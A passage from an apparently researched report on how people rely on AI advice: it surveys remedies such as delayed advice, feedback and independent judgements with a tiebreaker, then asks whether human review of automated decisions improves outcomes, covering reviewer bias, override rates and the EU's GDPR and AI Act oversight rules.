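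| Type of mistake | Advice shown immediately | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right prediction | 56 | 40 |
| Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 9 |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | not applicable | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The first experiment fits that conclusion, but the last one doesn't. In the last one, people who saw advice only after disagreeing with the AI rejected fewer of its right predictions but shared more of its mistakes (28 compared with 21). This design can't prevent mistakes that the user and the AI both make, because the user sees no advice when they agree. The difference in total mistakes could be due to chance.

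### Feedback and practice

People who never learn the right answers have little basis for deciding when to trust an AI, and few experiments tell participants the right answers. In the 74 papers that researchers re-examined for evidence of learning, a typical experiment also had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice.

Feedback seemed to help more when the AI also explained its advice, though its overall benefit is uncertain. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) compared people who had AI advice with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. With explanations but no feedback, people with AI did worse than that benchmark (g = −0.31). With both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the range of plausible values, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no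 clear difference.

This makes sense if feedback teaches people what a good explanation looks like. A referee who learns which drafts were wrong may notice that those drafts usually summarised the testimony without quoting it. The referee can then use the explanation to help judge the next draft, when before feedback it could only make the draft sound better.

The evidence is tentative because none of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback. Only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways. Li and colleagues' second experiment is also a reason for caution, because its participants received feedback during practice, but those with a miscalibrated AI made no better use of the advice afterwards. Ten photos may have been too few, or the warning about the AI's confidence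 may have discouraged people from using its advice.

Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A referee may learn of a wrong ruling only months later, if the claimant appeals again, and will rarely learn of mistakes that nobody challenged. An agency could instead have referees practice on old appeals that experts have carefully checked, including some where the tool was wrong.

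### Keeping human and AI judgements separate

The remedies so far all leave one person to decide whether to accept the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure that avoids this, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case independently.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
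4. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. They combined the AI's answers with the answers of every possible pair of people who had worked without advice, then compared the results with the answers of people who had received advice. The procedure was more accurate than the people who had received advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

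Most of the gain came from how the procedure settles disagreements between a person and the AI. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people who saw the advice adopted it 34 percent of the time, while a second person reached the right answer 71 percent of the time. The procedure did worse when the AI was wrong and the first answer was right. People who saw the advice then kept their answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person supported the first answer 47 percent of the time.

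We can apply these rates to the earlier example of 100 benefit appeals, in which the referee alone gets 70 right and the tool gets 80.

| Appeals | Right if the referee sees the advice | Right if a second referee settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| 60 where both are right at first | 60 | 60 |
| 20 where only the tool is right | 6.8 | 14.2 |
| 10 where only the referee is right | 8.0 | 4.7 |
| 10 where both are wrong | 0 | 0 |
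| **Total** | **74.8** | **78.9** |

The procedure rejects far fewer of the AI's right answers but accepts more of its wrong ones. Across the datasets, it was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than giving advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held elsewhere, the procedure would be more accurate overall only with an AI that was right more than about 53 percent of the time. The AIs in these datasets were right 77 percent of the time on average. In the example, always following the tool would still give 80 right rulings, slightly more than the procedure.

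The procedure also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally well in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51 percent of the time on that task, so the second person's judgment was barely better than chance. The second person's accuracy mattered in other tasks too. When the first person was among the least accurate third, the procedure beat AI advice by 17 points if the second person came from the most accurate third, but did about a point worse if that person was also from the least accurate third. An agency could therefore reserve its best referees for disagreements.

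The main drawback is the extra labour, since the procedure needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. In the comparison, people who received AI advice got no such extra help, so some of the gain may come from having another person, not from keeping the judgements separate. Nobody in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker, and people might judge a case differently if they knew it was disputed. The method also needs answers that either match or don't. Two people can agree or disagree on whether a claimant should win an appeal, but a long draft ruling may reach the right result for the wrong reasons.

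### Effects on both errors

| Remedy | Following wrong advice | Rejecting right advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence labels that point the right way | Less | Less | Moderate: one experiment with 184 people, but a best case |
| Warning about inflated scores, with practice feedback | Less | More | Weak: a comparison between two separate experiments |
| Explanations that defend the answer | Often more | Often less | Fairly strong that they persuade, but they add little accuracy overall |
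| Arguments for and against | Possibly less | Possibly less | Weak: 25 people per group |
| Disclosing specific limitations | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: an inconsistent effect on ratings, with no decisions measured |
| Answering first | Less in some studies, more in another | Unclear | Mixed |
| Advice on request | Possibly less | Slightly more | Weak to moderate: one experiment with 80 people |
| Advice only after disagreement | More shared mistakes overall | Less | Weak to moderate: one experiment with 86 people |
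| Feedback combined with explanations | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Tentative: better overall results, but no random assignment of feedback |
| Independent judgements with a tiebreaker | More | Much less | Moderate: better in all ten datasets, but never tried with real tiebreakers |

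## Whether human review deserves the trust it creates

Agencies and companies that use AI to make decisions about people often promise that a human will check the result. That promise alone can change attitudes. In Longoni and colleagues' Ohio example, it stopped distrust of one failed algorithm from spreading to another. Whether it also improves decisions depends on what reviewers do with the AI's output.

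### Fairness ratings when a human takes part

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, asked 1,598 Americans to rate, from 1 to 7, the fairness of three government procedures and the accuracy of their predictions. The procedures were predicting where violent crime will happen so that police can go there, choosing pupils for a school, and sending refugees to places where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about all three with the same division of labour between human and computer, and did not learn how any case turned out.

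| Who assesses the case and decides | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A human analyses every case, with an algorithm's assessment to hand, and decides | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| A human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| A human has the final say but usually goes by the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| An algorithm alone, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

The differences are modest. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.55, as Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume, a randomly chosen person who read about the first procedure would give a higher fairness rating than one who read about the last in roughly 60% of comparisons. Participants rated the two middle procedures almost equally fair, although the official usually just follows the algorithm in one and does all the work in the other.

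Expected accuracy explained part of the first procedure's lead. Participants may have overestimated that accuracy, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI advice do worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Expected accuracy did not explain the low score for the algorithm alone, so people seem to have some other objection to leaving humans out.

*Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in a random sample of the German population. In July 2021, the survey's 3,930 respondents rated the fairness of decisions about bank products, jobs, early release from prison and help for the unemployed. In some versions an algorithm decided, in others it gave an employee a recommendation, and in the rest an employee decided using information from a computer program. On average, people found the version with a recommendation about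 as fair as the mainly human one and fairer than the algorithm alone. They objected to full automation most strongly in hiring and prison release.

The German descriptions stated that an employee made the final decision, but not how carefully. Respondents had to make their own assumptions about that, as most people affected by a real decision would.

Giving individual reasons can also make an automated decision seem fairer, and may do so more effectively than human involvement. In the letters that Henning and Langenbach tested, such reasons raised the score of an automated decision by about 1.2 points out of 7. In the American experiment, full human analysis scored 0.56 points higher than the algorithm alone. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions in different countries.

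### What reviewers correct

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers stop an AI from discriminating. First, 528 people did timed sums and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were shown 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from each pair. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had done.

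Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "generic" AI that used applicants' gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.

The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, even though the instructions warned that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Their oversight did not prevent the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and some professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

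Money may explain part of this. The generic AI was right about 92 percent of the time and the fair one about 85 percent, so a professional who wanted to earn as much as possible had a reason to follow the generic one. But employers create similar incentives, and in follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The fair AI was fair only in the sense that it ignored two characteristics. It still used income, which often differs between men and women, so it may not have produced equal selection rates or equal error rates.

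Reviewers can also introduce a bias that the AI doesn't have. One such bias is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it matches what one already believes, such as a stereotype. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in 2022 by giving participants predictions of how well teachers would perform. When other evidence contradicted a prediction, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert, so they showed no sign of automation bias. However, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

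Those participants were members of the public. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, the pattern did not appear. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which was then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, the improvement might fade as officials forget the scandal.

Suppose a fraud model checks equal numbers of people from a majority group and a minority group, and wrongly flags 10 in each. A reviewer finds the flags in the minority group more plausible, so they clear only 2 of those 10 people, compared with 6 of the 10 in the majority group. The model treated the groups equally, but after review 4 people in the majority group and 8 in the minority group still face a false accusation. A count of corrections would still look good, because the reviewer corrected eight mistakes and made no new ones.

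*‘Just like I thought’* found a similar tendency among Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system. They trusted and followed recommendations that fitted their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. According to the paper, such officers can catch an AI's mistakes, but a fair AI is unlikely to correct theirs. In the extreme case, a reviewer who followed advice only when they already agreed with it would make the same decisions as without the AI, but those decisions would appear better supported.

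Evidence from real agencies is less complete. From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, and their group determined what help they could get. Clerks could move someone to a different group, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights organisation, reported that clerks did this in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

Staff who screened reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more willing to disagree. They used a risk score, but a software fault sometimes made it wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Having other information about each family probably helped them. The caseworkers in Wildeman and colleagues'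 transcripts also seldom let a score change their minds. Reviewers therefore don't always follow software, and those with their own knowledge of a case seem best placed to overrule it.

### Review that rarely changes anything

An override rate limits how much good a reviewer can do:

largest possible share of mistakes corrected = override rate ÷ system's error rate

Suppose an agency uses a tool to decide 1,000 claims, and the tool gets 100 wrong. A reviewer who changes 10 decisions can correct at most 10 of the mistakes, leaving 90. If the reviewer picks the 10 decisions at random, on average one change corrects a mistake and nine create new ones, leaving 108. In both situations, the agency can truthfully tell claimants that a person reviewed every decision.

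In the American experiment, people gave a fairness rating of 5.20 to a procedure in which a human analyses every case and 4.84 to one in which the human usually follows the algorithm. This suggests that an agency that claims to use the first procedure but uses the second gains 0.36 points of perceived fairness without improving any decisions. The people affected can't correct their opinion, because they see only their own letter.

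A low override rate can also occur when review is good. If the tool makes only 5 mistakes in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who changes 5 decisions may have found all of them. The override rate means little without the tool's error rate, which agencies often don't know because nobody has checked the decisions independently.

An agency could test whether human review improves decisions by slipping drafts with known errors, and drafts that experts have confirmed as correct, into a reviewer's ordinary work. It would then measure the share of bad drafts that the reviewer catches and the share of good ones that the reviewer spoils. Comparing these shares between groups of claimants would reveal selective adherence. The Joint Research Centre recommends something similar in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), EU Policy Lab's summary of its work. The centre calls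 for continuous monitoring and for giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. It also calls for guidance on when to override the AI, which the professionals had asked for.

### A hearing, a responsible person and an appeal

Human review has purposes besides correcting mistakes. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, reports that legal writers connect it with liability, procedural safeguards and personal autonomy. A claimant can tell a person about a hospital stay that isn't in any database. A named official can answer for the decision in court or before a parliamentary committee, which software can't do. Someone also has the power to change the decision if it is wrong.

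The override rate is an incomplete measure of human review, because a claimant who loses may still have had a fair hearing, which people valued in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The Americans' dislike of full automation also didn't come from a belief that it would be less accurate.

But each of these benefits depends on what the reviewer can do. A hearing is worth little if the official has five minutes and no authority to depart from the draft. The public can blame an official who signs rulings without understanding them, but that official doesn't control the outcome. Ljungholm (2026) argues that opaque systems turn the right to be heard into "an empty formality". It is hard to contest a score without knowing what went into it.

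The reply also supports a different kind of review from the one most agencies promise. Hearings and appeals require a person to listen to those who object, but they don't require a signature on every draft. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 drafts takes as long as spending 100 minutes on each of 100 appeals, and the longer review is far more likely to turn up something new. But this approach helps only people who appeal. Someone who doesn't understand the letter or has given up on the agency would get no review, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of the other decisions.

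### What EU law requires

The EU has two main sets of rules on human review, and only one fully applies. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Defenders of human review cite much the same benefits.

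The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

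Under this ruling, the test is how much the score influences the outcome in practice, not whether a human makes the final decision. The procedure in which an official usually relies on the algorithm alone might therefore count as automated, even though the Americans found it about as fair as a human decision. The court didn't say how strong the influence has to be. Its case concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agency that uses its own tool.

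Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, including by disregarding or reversing the output. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, judging by the professionals who followed the generic AI even after being warned that it could lead them to discriminate.

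*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights, so overseers have to consider those as well as catch inaccurate output. In hiring, a reviewer would have to apply EU non-discrimination law instead of simply accepting the provider's statistical measure of fairness. Courts have usually judged discrimination by the context of each case and less often by statistics, so the reviewer has no simple threshold to check against.

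Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the new dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 14, for stand-alone high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for high-risk AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

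The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponement does not change Article 22 of the GDPR, because the amended Act states that it does not affect the GDPR, apart from a few listed exceptions (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A bank that decides loan applications by score alone must therefore already comply with Article 22, while a bank whose staff have a real say has another year before Article 14 requires systems designed to help them resist automation bias.

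The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers how providers manage quality. The others were still in development.
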